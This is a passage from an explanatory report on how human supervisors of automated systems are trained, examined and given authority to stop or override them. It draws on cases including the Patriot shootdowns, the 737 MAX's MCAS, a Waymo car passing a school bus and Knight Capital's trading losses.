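This would explain much of the disagreement. On the phaser panel, the diagram led almost directly to an action, so if one accumulator had failed, the user could try the other. In PLANT, a change in one tank affected others over time, so getting from a principle to the right valve took a long chain of reasoning. The rules that Shepherd and colleagues taught shortened such a chain by specifying what to look for.

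The tests also measured different things. Kieras and Bovair's first experiment mostly tested how well people remembered and performed procedures they had practised. An explanation can make a list of steps easier to remember without helping anyone diagnose a new fault. Morris and Rouse tested people on new faults and found no benefit from principles.

Engineering knowledge is more clearly useful to the person who has to repair the system. A mechanic has to find the broken part, whereas a driver may only have to recognise that the brakes are failing and stop. In *Problem Solving in a Natural Task as a Function of Experience*, Lancaster and Kolodner studied student mechanics diagnosing faults in cars. As the students gained experience, they learned more about which symptoms went with which failures, understood cause and effect in the car better and became better at troubleshooting. Because these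 improvements came together, we cannot tell from the study which one mattered most.

None of these experiments included a supervisor who had spent years with a system, and most of the machines were simple. They support a modest rule for how much engineering to teach: include a fact about the system's inner workings if it changes what the supervisor should do. Supervisors should know when two displays take their readings from the same sensor, because they should then not use one to confirm the other, but they usually don't need the sensor's circuit diagram.

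### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is a US missile system that defends against aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks an object, its computer classifies it, and the crew either approves the engagement or lets the system fire automatically. Switching modes changes who makes the decision.

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base. Both men aboard died. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew received no reply to an electronic request for identification. They had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

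On 2 April, another Patriot engagement destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. That time, the system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, and the Tornado's flight path met those criteria. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising general threats and spent too little time on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. It had also taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

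The crew knew how to operate the Patriot, but they also needed to know its limits, specifically how easily it could mistake an aircraft for a missile. Domain knowledge would have helped too, because the chance that a warning is false depends on what weapons the enemy has and uses.

Hawley and colleagues, who studied Patriot crews for the US Army Research Laboratory, argued that automation had turned the crews into supervisors while their training still prepared them to be operators. They report that the official inquiries into the shootings criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills rather than high-level judgment". Crews learned to respond to a particular display with a particular action. Hawley and colleagues argued that such drills suit tasks like setting up the equipment, but not conducting an air battle.

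They borrowed a better scheme from research on expertise in sport. Declarative knowledge is the facts and rules, tactical knowledge is for deciding what to do, and procedural knowledge is for carrying out the decision. They observed that Patriot instructors taught facts in the classroom and button presses in the simulator, but neglected tactical knowledge. A crew might therefore know that the computer sometimes misclassifies aircraft without ever having had to decide what to do about a doubtful track.

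Better knowledge might still not have saved the Tornado. The battery's communications equipment had not all arrived, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace, and they had only a minute to resolve any doubt. They also could not safely distrust every warning, because Patriot had successfully engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles in automatic mode. They needed to know which classifications to doubt and to have a way to check them.

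Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons as reissued in January 2023, requires training and doctrine that enable operators and commanders to understand how a system's autonomy functions, what it can do and where its limits lie under realistic operating conditions, including when an enemy is trying to interfere. The directive also calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

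The directive does not require operators to study engineering. Its emphasis on realistic conditions matters more, because a crew can learn a limit from a manual and still fail to recognise it on a crowded screen. The directive also sensibly includes commanders, because a commander who orders a battery into automatic mode has made part of the firing decision in advance and needs to know what the system is likely to mistake for a target.

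### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Patriot crews had been poorly prepared for a function they used every day. Boeing had not told 737 MAX pilots about one of the functions on their aircraft.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle more like its predecessors. When a sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. It relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly.

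Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The company expected it to operate rarely and thought that pilots would treat a malfunction as a runaway stabiliser, a fault for which they already had a procedure. They would switch off the stabiliser's electric motor and move the stabiliser with a hand wheel. On this reasoning, pilots did not need to know why the stabiliser was moving to stop it.

Some evidence supports Boeing's view. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew had never heard of MCAS, but they eventually switched off the electric motor and completed the flight. They did not record in the aircraft's log that they had switched it off.

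The next morning, the same aircraft took off with another crew, and MCAS again pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than twenty times, but the pilots never used the cut-off switches. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Indonesian investigators concluded that the lack of guidance on MCAS had made it harder for pilots to respond properly.

The procedure was useful only to a crew who recognised that it applied. Pilots expected a runaway stabiliser to keep moving, but MCAS stopped when they corrected it and started again a few seconds later. The faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and made the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later found that Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' reactions had not included these alerts.

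After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered that the manual include instructions for this kind of fault, and Boeing told airlines about MCAS. But on 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another sensor failure, killing 157 people. The crew used the cut-off switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They appear to have restored electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

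A pilot without engineering training could have learned the essential facts in a few minutes: MCAS exists, one bad sensor can trigger it, it activates again after the pilot corrects it, the switches stop it, and delay could make the hand wheel impossible to turn. But the second crash showed that teaching people about a dangerous design does not make it safe. Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how often it could activate, and the regulator required new pilot training.

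### The school bus in Austin

Engineering knowledge would have been little help to a remote assistant who misjudged a traffic situation in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that a school bus stopped at about 7:55 a.m. to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-vehicle company, approached from the opposite direction and stopped. Three other cars drove past the bus.

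The Waymo car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on past the extended stop arms. Another car followed, bringing the number of vehicles that passed the bus to six, none of which hit a child.

The car's software safely stopped the car and requested help, but a person misjudged the scene. That person needed to know what an active school bus looks like and what Texas law requires of drivers on a road with no central divider.

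The assistant also needed to know what the car would do with the answer. The wrong "no" sent the car past a bus that was loading children. A wrong "yes" would have caused only a short delay, so an assistant in doubt would have done better to leave the car where it was.

It is still unclear why the assistant answered incorrectly. The NTSB's account does not describe the picture on the assistant's screen, the time available or the assistant's training. The assistant may have misread the scene, had a poor view or pressed the wrong button. The question also combined two judgements, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "no" to either would have had the same effect.

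The investigation was still preliminary in September 2026, and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported that the agency had added another Austin incident, from 25 March. When the investigation opened in January, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that it would likely take 12 to 14 months. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the autonomous-vehicle safety specialist Philip Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months.

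Human error in one case does not rule out software faults in the others. In December 2025, Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles for a software update because its cars could pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping. The company said it had finished installing the update by mid-November. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a new inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the update had worked. The regulator said that most of the incidents had happened after the update. In a statement reported in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

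A supervisor's knowledge of the system's limits can become wrong when a software update removes a limit, or when the company announces that it has removed one that remains. Koopman asks how anyone can be confident that a fault is fixed when a company says so. Until the company has evidence from actual use that the fix works, it should tell supervisors to assume the fault could still occur.

### Questions to answer before taking charge

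The van company can turn all this into interview questions. The former driver can probably already answer the ones about streets and deliveries, and the engineer can teach her most of the rest without sending her on a software course. Her answers should apply to the version of the software now running on the vans. She should know from memory anything she would need when she has only minutes to act.

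1. **What does good output look like, and how would you notice bad output if no alarm sounded?** She should be able to pick out a suspicious delivery from a page of records marked as successful.
2. **What can the system do without an instruction from you?** The answer should include what triggers each action and whether the system will repeat it after you correct it.
3. **Which mode is it in now, and how can you tell?** She should also know what changes when a van switches modes, and whether it can switch by itself.
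4. **When is the system unreliable, and what does it tend to confuse with what?** "Bad weather" is too vague. "In low sun, the vans can miss a temporary no-entry sign" is something she can watch for.
5. **Which readings depend on the same sensor or data?** Two screens that use the same faulty map cannot confirm each other.
6. **Which faults are still open, and how do you know that the others are fixed?** A note that the engineers have installed an update is only half an answer.
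7. **If the system sends you a question, what will it do with each answer?** She should know which mistake is more dangerous, and what a van does if nobody replies.
8. **How do you stop it, and what could make stopping it harder?** For a van, this includes losing the radio link and stopping in the path of an ambulance.
9. **Which faults have a procedure, and what would show you that the procedure does not fit?** She should be able to describe a fault that looks similar but needs a different response.
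10. **What would you have to ask an engineer, and how quickly could you get an answer?** The company's unannounced calls at night should already have shown how long an answer takes.

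## Training, examining and keeping supervisors in practice

The former delivery driver could answer every interview question correctly and still miss a silent failure on a quiet night. Before she takes charge of a shift, the van company must check that she meets the entry requirements, teach her the vans, let her practise failures in a simulator and watch her work beside a qualified colleague. Someone must then examine her and sign her off. After that, she needs enough recent practice to stay qualified, retraining when the software changes, and a clear rule for when she must leave the desk.

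Reactor operators, airline pilots and emergency responders go through most of these steps. The three sectors differ in how much they rely on examinations, logged hours and observed work.

### Reactor operators

eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* (1987), Part 55 of the federal nuclear regulations, sets out the US rules for reactor operators. The NRC has amended it many times since. An applicant must have a medical examination, the employer's training course and proof that the plant needs another operator. They must also have made at least five significant control movements that change the reactor's power or its chain reaction, at the plant or on a simulator that copies its control room.

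The written examination draws on 14 topics, from reactor physics to emergency procedures, and the usual pass mark is 80 per cent. Senior operators, who direct the others, must learn seven more. In the operating test, the applicant walks through the plant with an examiner and handles normal and emergency conditions, usually on the simulator. The company may write both tests and mark the written one, but the NRC must approve them first. An applicant who fails must wait two months to apply again, six months after a second failure, and two years after each later one.

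The licence covers one plant, lasts six years and ends when the operator leaves the company. To stay active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under direction, including a full tour of the plant and the shift handovers, before returning to the controls.

Because ordinary shifts give little practice at accidents, operators also take an operating test every year and a written examination in each retraining cycle of up to 24 months. In the standard programme, they practise responding to a loss of cooling water every year, including how the reactor behaves when its water boils, the condition that misled the crew at Three Mile Island. They practise responding to the failure of an automatic control system every two years. The NRC can approve a different programme if the company bases it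 on a systematic analysis of the job.

The employer normally runs these later tests, although the NRC may give them instead. This arrangement looks likely to last for now. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* lists the eight parts of the regulations that the NRC proposed to rewrite in July 2026, and Part 55 is not among them.

### Airline pilots and emergency responders

Airlines rely more on experience. A US airline pilot generally needs 1,500 flying hours for the full licence, though military pilots and some graduates can start with fewer. Pilots also need a separate qualification for each type of jet. A captain who is new to a jet then flies about 25 hours of ordinary service under a check pilot's supervision.

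To stay current, a pilot must make three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type every 90 days. Captains also take a simulator check every year and either another check or a training session six months later. A pilot who fails a required manoeuvre may train and try again, but cannot fly for the airline until they pass. Many large airlines use an approved alternative programme with different intervals.

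US firefighting agencies assess trainees at real incidents because they cannot schedule a wildfire for an examination. Each trainee has a position task book, which lists everything a person must be able to do in a particular post. The trainee does the job while someone qualified watches and initials each task. A final evaluator recommends the trainee, and the trainee's own agency decides whether to certify them.

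Some tasks, such as responding to a serious accident, come up too rarely for a trainee to wait for them, so the evaluator can assess them through a simulation or an interview. A task book normally expires if the trainee does not begin the tasks within three years. Once certified, most responders lose their qualification after five years without working in the post or a related one. For those in air operations or dispatch, the limit is three years.

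| | Reactor operator | Airline captain | Responder with a task book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for qualifying | Written examination and operating test | Flying hours, examinations and a qualification for the type | Every listed task, performed in front of an evaluator |
| Who approves | NRC | Aviation authority, and then the airline's check pilot | The responder's agency, on an evaluator's recommendation |
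| Recent practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | One assignment in three or five years |
| Regular re-examination | Operating test every year, written examination at least every two years | Simulator check every year, with a check or training in between | No fixed examination |
| Return after a lapse | 40 hours under direction | Supervised take-offs and landings, including a simulated engine failure | The agency reassesses the responder |

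The task book suits a new kind of supervisor better than a minimum number of hours, because nobody yet knows how many hours the job takes to learn. It also shows which tasks a trainee has never done. But it depends on the evaluator, who may be a friend of the trainee or badly short of staff. A long gap between assignments may do little harm to someone who does similar work every day, but five years is far too long for someone who practices only during rare failures.

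### What pilots forget

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested which skills fade when automation does most of the flying. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator with parts of the automation taken away.

The pilots had lost little of their skill at flying by hand. During the arrival, without the autopilot or the display that tells a pilot how to move the controls, they went off course on only one of 48 assignments. They missed seven of 48 assigned speeds and five of 48 assigned heights, compared with four speeds and one height when the autopilot was flying. These differences were not statistically significant, even though only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying this way.

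The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. When they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, nearly all could tune the equipment and reach the first beacon. But four did not set the final approach course printed on their charts, three descended below the minimum height, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the approach. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a navigation error.

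The researchers also secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures. When one altimeter went wrong, all 16 pilots remarked on it, but only 11 visibly checked the other altimeters. Twelve followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned height. When the researchers made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, eight of them at least four times.

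These pilots could usually notice a fault but had difficulty diagnosing it and keeping it from affecting the flight. Nearly all of them would therefore have passed a test that stops when the candidate says "something is wrong."

Pilots who reported more mind wandering made more navigation errors and took longer to recover from the false airspeed. Casner and colleagues suggest that following the automation's work closely may help maintain these mental skills. But they tested each pilot only once, so they cannot show how skilled anyone had been before, and pilots who navigate poorly may also be more prone to mind wandering. Earlier research they describe found the same pattern in pilots who stopped flying for four months. Their hand-eye skills held up, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations declined.

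A van supervisor therefore needs practice at working out what the fleet is doing more urgently than she needs practice at pressing the stop button. She should regularly have to find the cause of a strange pattern of deliveries without help from the software.

### Training with a system that fails

A trainee who has only seen the automation work may find it hard to take warnings about its failures seriously. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether experiencing failures has more effect than a warning. They had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. In training, some saw the aid miss faults, while the others were only told that it might fail.

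People who had experienced the misses relied less on the alarms afterwards and made fewer omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others did, and they were just as likely to make commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation.

In a related experiment from the same laboratory, trainees who had seen a false diagnosis during training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard a warning, although many still checked too little. Together, the two experiments suggest that instructors should simulate each way the system can fail, because caution about one type of failure may not carry over to others. Both were small laboratory studies, and neither shows how long the caution lasts.

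Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed and whether they had already seen it fail once. Failures affected people's later behaviour more than periods when the aid worked well. Even a few practice failures in training may therefore offset some of the trust that builds up over months of quiet shifts.

Training has limits, though. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, both experts and beginners check automation too little when they are busy with other tasks, and simple practice does not fix this. It also concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from giving too much weight to automated advice. This is consistent with the Berlin experiments, in which training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The van company would still need a display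 that makes checking easy and a workload that leaves time for it.

### Training remote staff

There is little research on people who drive or assist vehicles remotely. In *Kraftfahrzeugführen in Teleoperation*, a study for Germany's federal road research institute, Maag, Gary and Neukum (2025) found hardly any scientific publications on remote drivers' aptitude or qualifications. They therefore interviewed 19 experts, compared the rules for other kinds of driving and discussed the results at a workshop.

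They recommend that remote drivers be at least 21, hold a licence for the class of vehicle and have three years of active driving experience. Candidates should meet the stricter medical standard that Germany applies to lorry and bus drivers. Candidates should also take a separate test of how well they pick out relevant information on a screen, because good eyesight on the road does not guarantee this skill.

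The proposed training covers every driving task in the job and ends with a theoretical and a practical examination. The examiner should have taken no part in the training. Instructors who examine their own trainees tend to ask about what they taught, so they are unlikely to discover gaps in the training.

The permit would last no more than five years. The employer would regularly check remote drivers through accompanied drives, simulator tests or recordings of how well they keep to their lane and adjust their speed. The drivers would also spend time driving a real vehicle, which seems sensible for people who otherwise see the road only through cameras.

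These recommendations rest on expert judgement, and nobody has yet shown that drivers who meet them have fewer accidents. They also cover only remote driving. Remote assistants need the screen test and the independent examination just as much, but recordings of lane-keeping would not show whether they can do tasks such as recognising a school bus.

Companies are setting their own training courses. The Straits Times' *No hands on steering wheel, but fully alert* describes the safety operators who ride in Singapore's self-driving shuttles and take over when necessary. The transport company ComfortDelGro gives its operators three weeks of practical training in Guangzhou. A supervisor at its competitor Grab trained for a month in the vehicle's technical details, pre-journey checks and manual control, and has since qualified to look after several vehicles from a control centre. It is hard to judge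 a course by its length without knowing which failures the trainees practised and what they had to do to pass.

### The Predator B crash near Nogales

Shortly before four in the morning on 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone crashed in Arizona while patrolling the border for US Customs and Border Protection. It hit the ground within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt. The pilot was in a ground control station at an army airfield in Sierra Vista.

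The station had two similar consoles, one for flying the drone and one for its camera. Each had a lever whose function depended on how the crew were using the console. On the flying console, the middle position cut off the engine's fuel. On the camera console, the same position locked the camera's iris, and the crew usually left the lever there.

The console controlling the aircraft locked up, so the pilot transferred control to a second console. He should first have followed a checklist and matched the lever positions on the two consoles. According to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, he told investigators that he was in a "hurry" and did not do so. The second console took over with its lever in the middle position, and the engine stopped. An alarm sounded, but the system used the same tone for every warning, and a technician in the room thought it meant the satellite connection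 had been lost.

The pilot had done most of his unmanned flying on an earlier model, the Predator A. According to Aviation Accident Summaries, which reproduces the NTSB's account, the border agency had given him verbal approval to fly the Predator B if his instructor was in the control station, which was not its normal practice. The instructor was in another building and came in only after the crew had shut down the station and the drone had begun its automatic procedure for a lost link.

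NTSB's *Brief of Aviation Accident Unmanned Aircraft Crash Near Nogales International Airport* (2007) names the skipped checklist and the absent instructor in the probable cause. It lists the repeated lock-ups, inadequate maintenance and the agency's weak oversight as contributing factors. AVweb's *NTSB Cites Range Of Safety Issues In UAV Investigation* reported that the board also found the pilot was not proficient in emergency procedures.

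The NTSB made 22 recommendations, 17 of them to the border agency. It asked the agency to revise its training to make pilots proficient in emergency procedures, and to have a backup pilot, or someone who could provide equivalent safety, readily available during flights. It also called for changes that would prevent accidental engine shutdowns, distinguish urgent warnings from minor ones and fix the lock-ups.

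Better training or a lever with only one function might have saved the drone. The agency had waived a qualification on one condition, then let the flight go ahead without meeting that condition. An employer that approves someone to work only with a second person should prevent the shift from starting until that second person has logged in.

### When a complete record hides a missing skill

The Nogales pilot's approval at least showed that he was not fully qualified. A gap in training is harder to find when every item on the record has been signed off. In Casner and colleagues' experiment, seven of the 16 pilots said they had at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training. Those seven handled the faulty instruments no better than the others.

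The researchers thought the training might cover only a few familiar failures. They cite an earlier experiment in which 18 airline pilots faced three emergencies from their standard training. The pilots responded well when each emergency came in the usual way, but when it came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied much more from pilot to pilot. The pilots had practised the responses many times but had seldom had to recognise the emergency first.

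A record can mislead in other ways. Attending a course is not evidence of skill, and a supervisor can meet a rule on recent practice with a year of quiet shifts and no takeovers. The record may also refer to an older version of the system. Pilots of earlier Boeing 737s, for example, moved to the MAX after a short computer course that did not mention MCAS.

The best tests take away the cues that normally give the answer away:

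- The examiner turns off an alarm in the simulator and waits to see whether the candidate notices the wrong output.
- A familiar fault appears at an unexpected moment or with different symptoms.
- The software recommends the wrong action, and the candidate has to find the evidence against it.
- A colleague carries out the candidate's orders but offers no hints, as the copilot did in Casner and colleagues' experiment.
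- Some sessions contain no fault at all, so that a candidate who stops everything at the first oddity does not pass.

The examiner should give separate marks for noticing a fault, diagnosing it and recovering from it, and should repeat some of the tests without notice a few months later. All the tests should use a simulator or a replay of old data, because planting faults in a live system could cause the accident the tests are meant to prevent. Supervisors who suspect a trick may also ignore a real warning.

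### A programme for the van company

The van company builds its simulator from recordings of past shifts, and the engineer can insert faults into them. The former driver spends two weeks with the engineer learning the vans' modes and limits, then works through a task book. Her tasks include finding a map error from delivery records, stopping part of the fleet and correcting a remote assistant who has misread a scene. She does the common tasks on real shifts and the rare ones in the simulator.

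At first, the company has no qualified supervisor to watch the former driver, so the engineer and the depot manager assess her together. The engineer can judge her diagnosis, and the depot manager can judge how well she handles a busy control room. A manager from another depot, who has not trained her, gives the final test. Once the former driver has qualified, she can evaluate the next trainees.

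To stay qualified, she works at least six shifts a quarter and takes one unannounced simulator test a month. No study shows that these are the right numbers, so the company adjusts them if results fall from one test to the next. German law requires a technical supervisor's helpers to take a yearly test on simulated faults, which would count as one of her twelve monthly tests. If she has been away for three months, she works three shifts beside another supervisor before taking charge again.

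Software updates need a separate rule because the vans may change every few weeks. If an update changes neither the vans' behaviour nor the control-room displays, a written note is enough. If it changes what a van does by itself or when it signals for help, every supervisor should practise with the new version before their next shift. The engineer who wrote the update should not classify it alone, because they may not realise what would surprise a supervisor.

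A supervisor who fails a test works as a remote assistant until she has retrained and passed. She keeps her pay during this time so that nobody has a reason to hide a weakness. If several supervisors fail in the same way, the company looks for a fault in the training or the display before blaming them. Someone who falsifies a record or knowingly works without a required colleague loses the post. The company trains two more supervisors than its rota needs. Otherwise, the first failed test would leave a night shift uncovered, and the manager would be tempted to let the supervisor who failed work anyway.

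## Giving the supervisor authority to act

The former delivery driver has passed her test and can recognize a silent failure. On her first night in charge, she could still spend ten minutes trying to reach someone who will let her stop the vans. The company can prevent this by writing down in advance which decisions she can make herself.

Authority includes several powers, and one person need not hold them all. A company may trust a supervisor to stop its whole fleet of vans when she only suspects a problem, but require an engineer's agreement before the vans move again.

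### Six separate powers

Stopping a system means halting it or putting it into its safest available state. Overriding it means leaving it running but replacing one of its decisions, or allowing something its software has blocked. A supervisor may also need to depart from a rule, for instance by leaving a van where company policy forbids parking. She may have to call in staff, pay for tow trucks, ask the police for help and restart the system when the trouble is over.

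| Power | Who should hold it | What the written grant must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The supervisor on shift, and anyone else who sees an immediate danger | How much of the system each person may stop, which signs oblige them to stop it, and a promise not to punish an honest mistake |
| Override | The supervisor for everyday decisions, but only together with an engineer for a safety limit | Which decisions it covers, how long an override lasts and who checks it |
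| Depart from a rule | A qualified person who can act in time | Which rules it covers, what counts as an emergency and when to report the departure |
| Commit people and money | The supervisor up to a limit, and a manager above it | The sum, the staff she may call in and what she may do if the manager does not answer |
| Call outside help | Everyone in the control room | The numbers to ring, and a statement that nobody needs approval |
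| Restart | Someone who knows why the system stopped, with a second person's agreement | The evidence they need, who may refuse and which parts restart first |

Whoever is watching the system should have the authority to stop it, because a needless stop usually does less harm than a late one. They should also be allowed to call the fire service, since a needless call does little harm. Companies are more likely to forget to give the supervisor authority to spend money. A supervisor who is allowed to stop a hundred vans but not to hire a tow truck can block a street and have no way to clear it.

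### Emergency powers in aircraft and reactors

Aviation gives one person broad powers. *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, section 91.3 of the US aviation rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft and gives them final authority over it. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any of the general flying rules in Part 91 as far as the emergency requires. The pilot must send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a written report if the agency asks for one.

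The FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a chapter of its manual for pilots, adds a duty to warn the people a deviation affects. A pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance must tell the controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance. The pilot therefore acts first, then warns others, and explains later. That order suits any supervisor who handles failures that develop too quickly to consult a manager first.

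The pilot may deviate from the rules only as far as the emergency requires. A pilot with a dying passenger may exceed the speed limit on the way to the nearest airport, but may not take a shortcut unrelated to the emergency.

Nuclear regulators are more cautious about who decides. Section 50.54(x) of the Code of Federal Regulations lets a plant depart from its licence or its technical specifications, the detailed limits on how it may run. The action must be reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and the staff must see no permitted action at that moment that would protect the public equally well. Under section 50.54(y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the action first.

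The words "at least" caused confusion about who decides when a manager is present. In 2004, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved a template for security plans under which even the plant's emergency director needed a senior operator's approval. Some in the industry thought this contradicted the agency's earlier position. The NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft published for comment, explained that the senior operator is only the lowest-ranking person who may approve a departure. If more senior staff are available, they make the decision. They need neither a licence nor the senior operator's agreement, although a plant may choose to require that agreement.

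This reading respects the chain of command, but it carries two risks. A manager without a licence may understand the reactor less well than the operator he replaces. The operator may also delay the response while finding out whether a manager is "available". A plant can avoid both risks by writing down that the senior operator decides unless a named manager has already taken charge, and that the manager must hear the operator's advice first.

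The NRC's rules for new kinds of reactor, Part 53, were still a proposal in October 2024 but are now in the Code of Federal Regulations. The section *Facility licensee requirements* repeats the emergency power almost word for word. At plants whose safety does not depend on human action, it lets a generally licensed operator approve the departure. The NRC has thus kept the power but relaxed the qualification for approving its use. This makes sense, because even a plant that rarely needs people may one day need someone with the authority to act.

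Under the same section, a plant may vary its output to follow demand only if an automatic system or a licensed operator can immediately reject a demand that would threaten safe operation. A van supervisor needs similar authority to refuse when the sales department wants deliveries to continue through a snowstorm.

The van company cannot copy these emergency powers in full. Regulators gave them to pilots and reactor operators, but an employer can waive only its own rules. For example, it may let the supervisor ignore its parking policy but not send a van through a red light.

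### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares by mistake for 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the share markets, investigated. Its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a software update.

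On 27 July, Knight began installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, the program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked his work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and had not retested the function. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

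Between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, the eighth server received customers' orders and sent smaller orders without stopping. Senior staff soon saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the router. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell which program was responsible.

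Knight left the technology team to find the fault while the router was still trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made things worse because Power Peg was still on those servers and began to run there too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, 212 customer orders had resulted in 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares that it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own.

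Knight lost an average of more than $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. At that rate, someone at Knight should have stopped the router before looking for the cause. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and no supervisory procedures to guide staff through a serious incident. It did not find that anyone had asked to stop the router and been refused. A formal right to stop it would have helped only if somebody had also known when and how to use that right.

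### The kill function in European trading

Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have the "kill functionality" that Knight lacked, meaning the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the markets it is connected to. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order, so it can stop one without stopping the rest.

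Cancelling orders would not have been enough at Knight, where millions of orders had already gone through. Other articles partly address this problem. A trading system must switch itself off after repeating a strategy a set number of times and stay off until a designated staff member turns it back on. Real-time alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. The firm must also have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm in an orderly way and managing the positions left over.

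The regulation lets each firm decide who may use the kill function, but requires a documented policy on its use. Compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the rules, must either have direct access to the function or always be able to reach someone who does. The firm must give its risk and compliance staff enough authority to challenge the traders when an algorithm disrupts the market. It must also test its contact procedures for out-of-hours emergencies, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in time.

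These rules treat overriding a limit as a separate power. If an automatic control blocks an order that the firm still wants to send, the European Commission allows a temporary exception for that trade alone, in exceptional circumstances. The risk department must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it. The van company could apply the same test before letting a van drive on after its software has stopped it.

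The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows firms to have separate switches and procedures for separate systems, as long as a single decision can withdraw all orders immediately. This standard is useful for other industries too, because a supervisor does not really have the power to stop the vans if doing so takes three people with three passwords.

A supplier can also prevent a supervisor from acting. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) advises that a firm using an outside company's algorithm should be able to suspend or terminate it without that company's consent. The advice is not binding, but any employer that rents its automation should put the same condition in the contract.

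### The blackout of August 2003

Unlike Knight's staff, who saw their problem soon after the market opened, the operators in the Ohio control room of the electricity company FirstEnergy did not know they had a problem on 14 August 2003.

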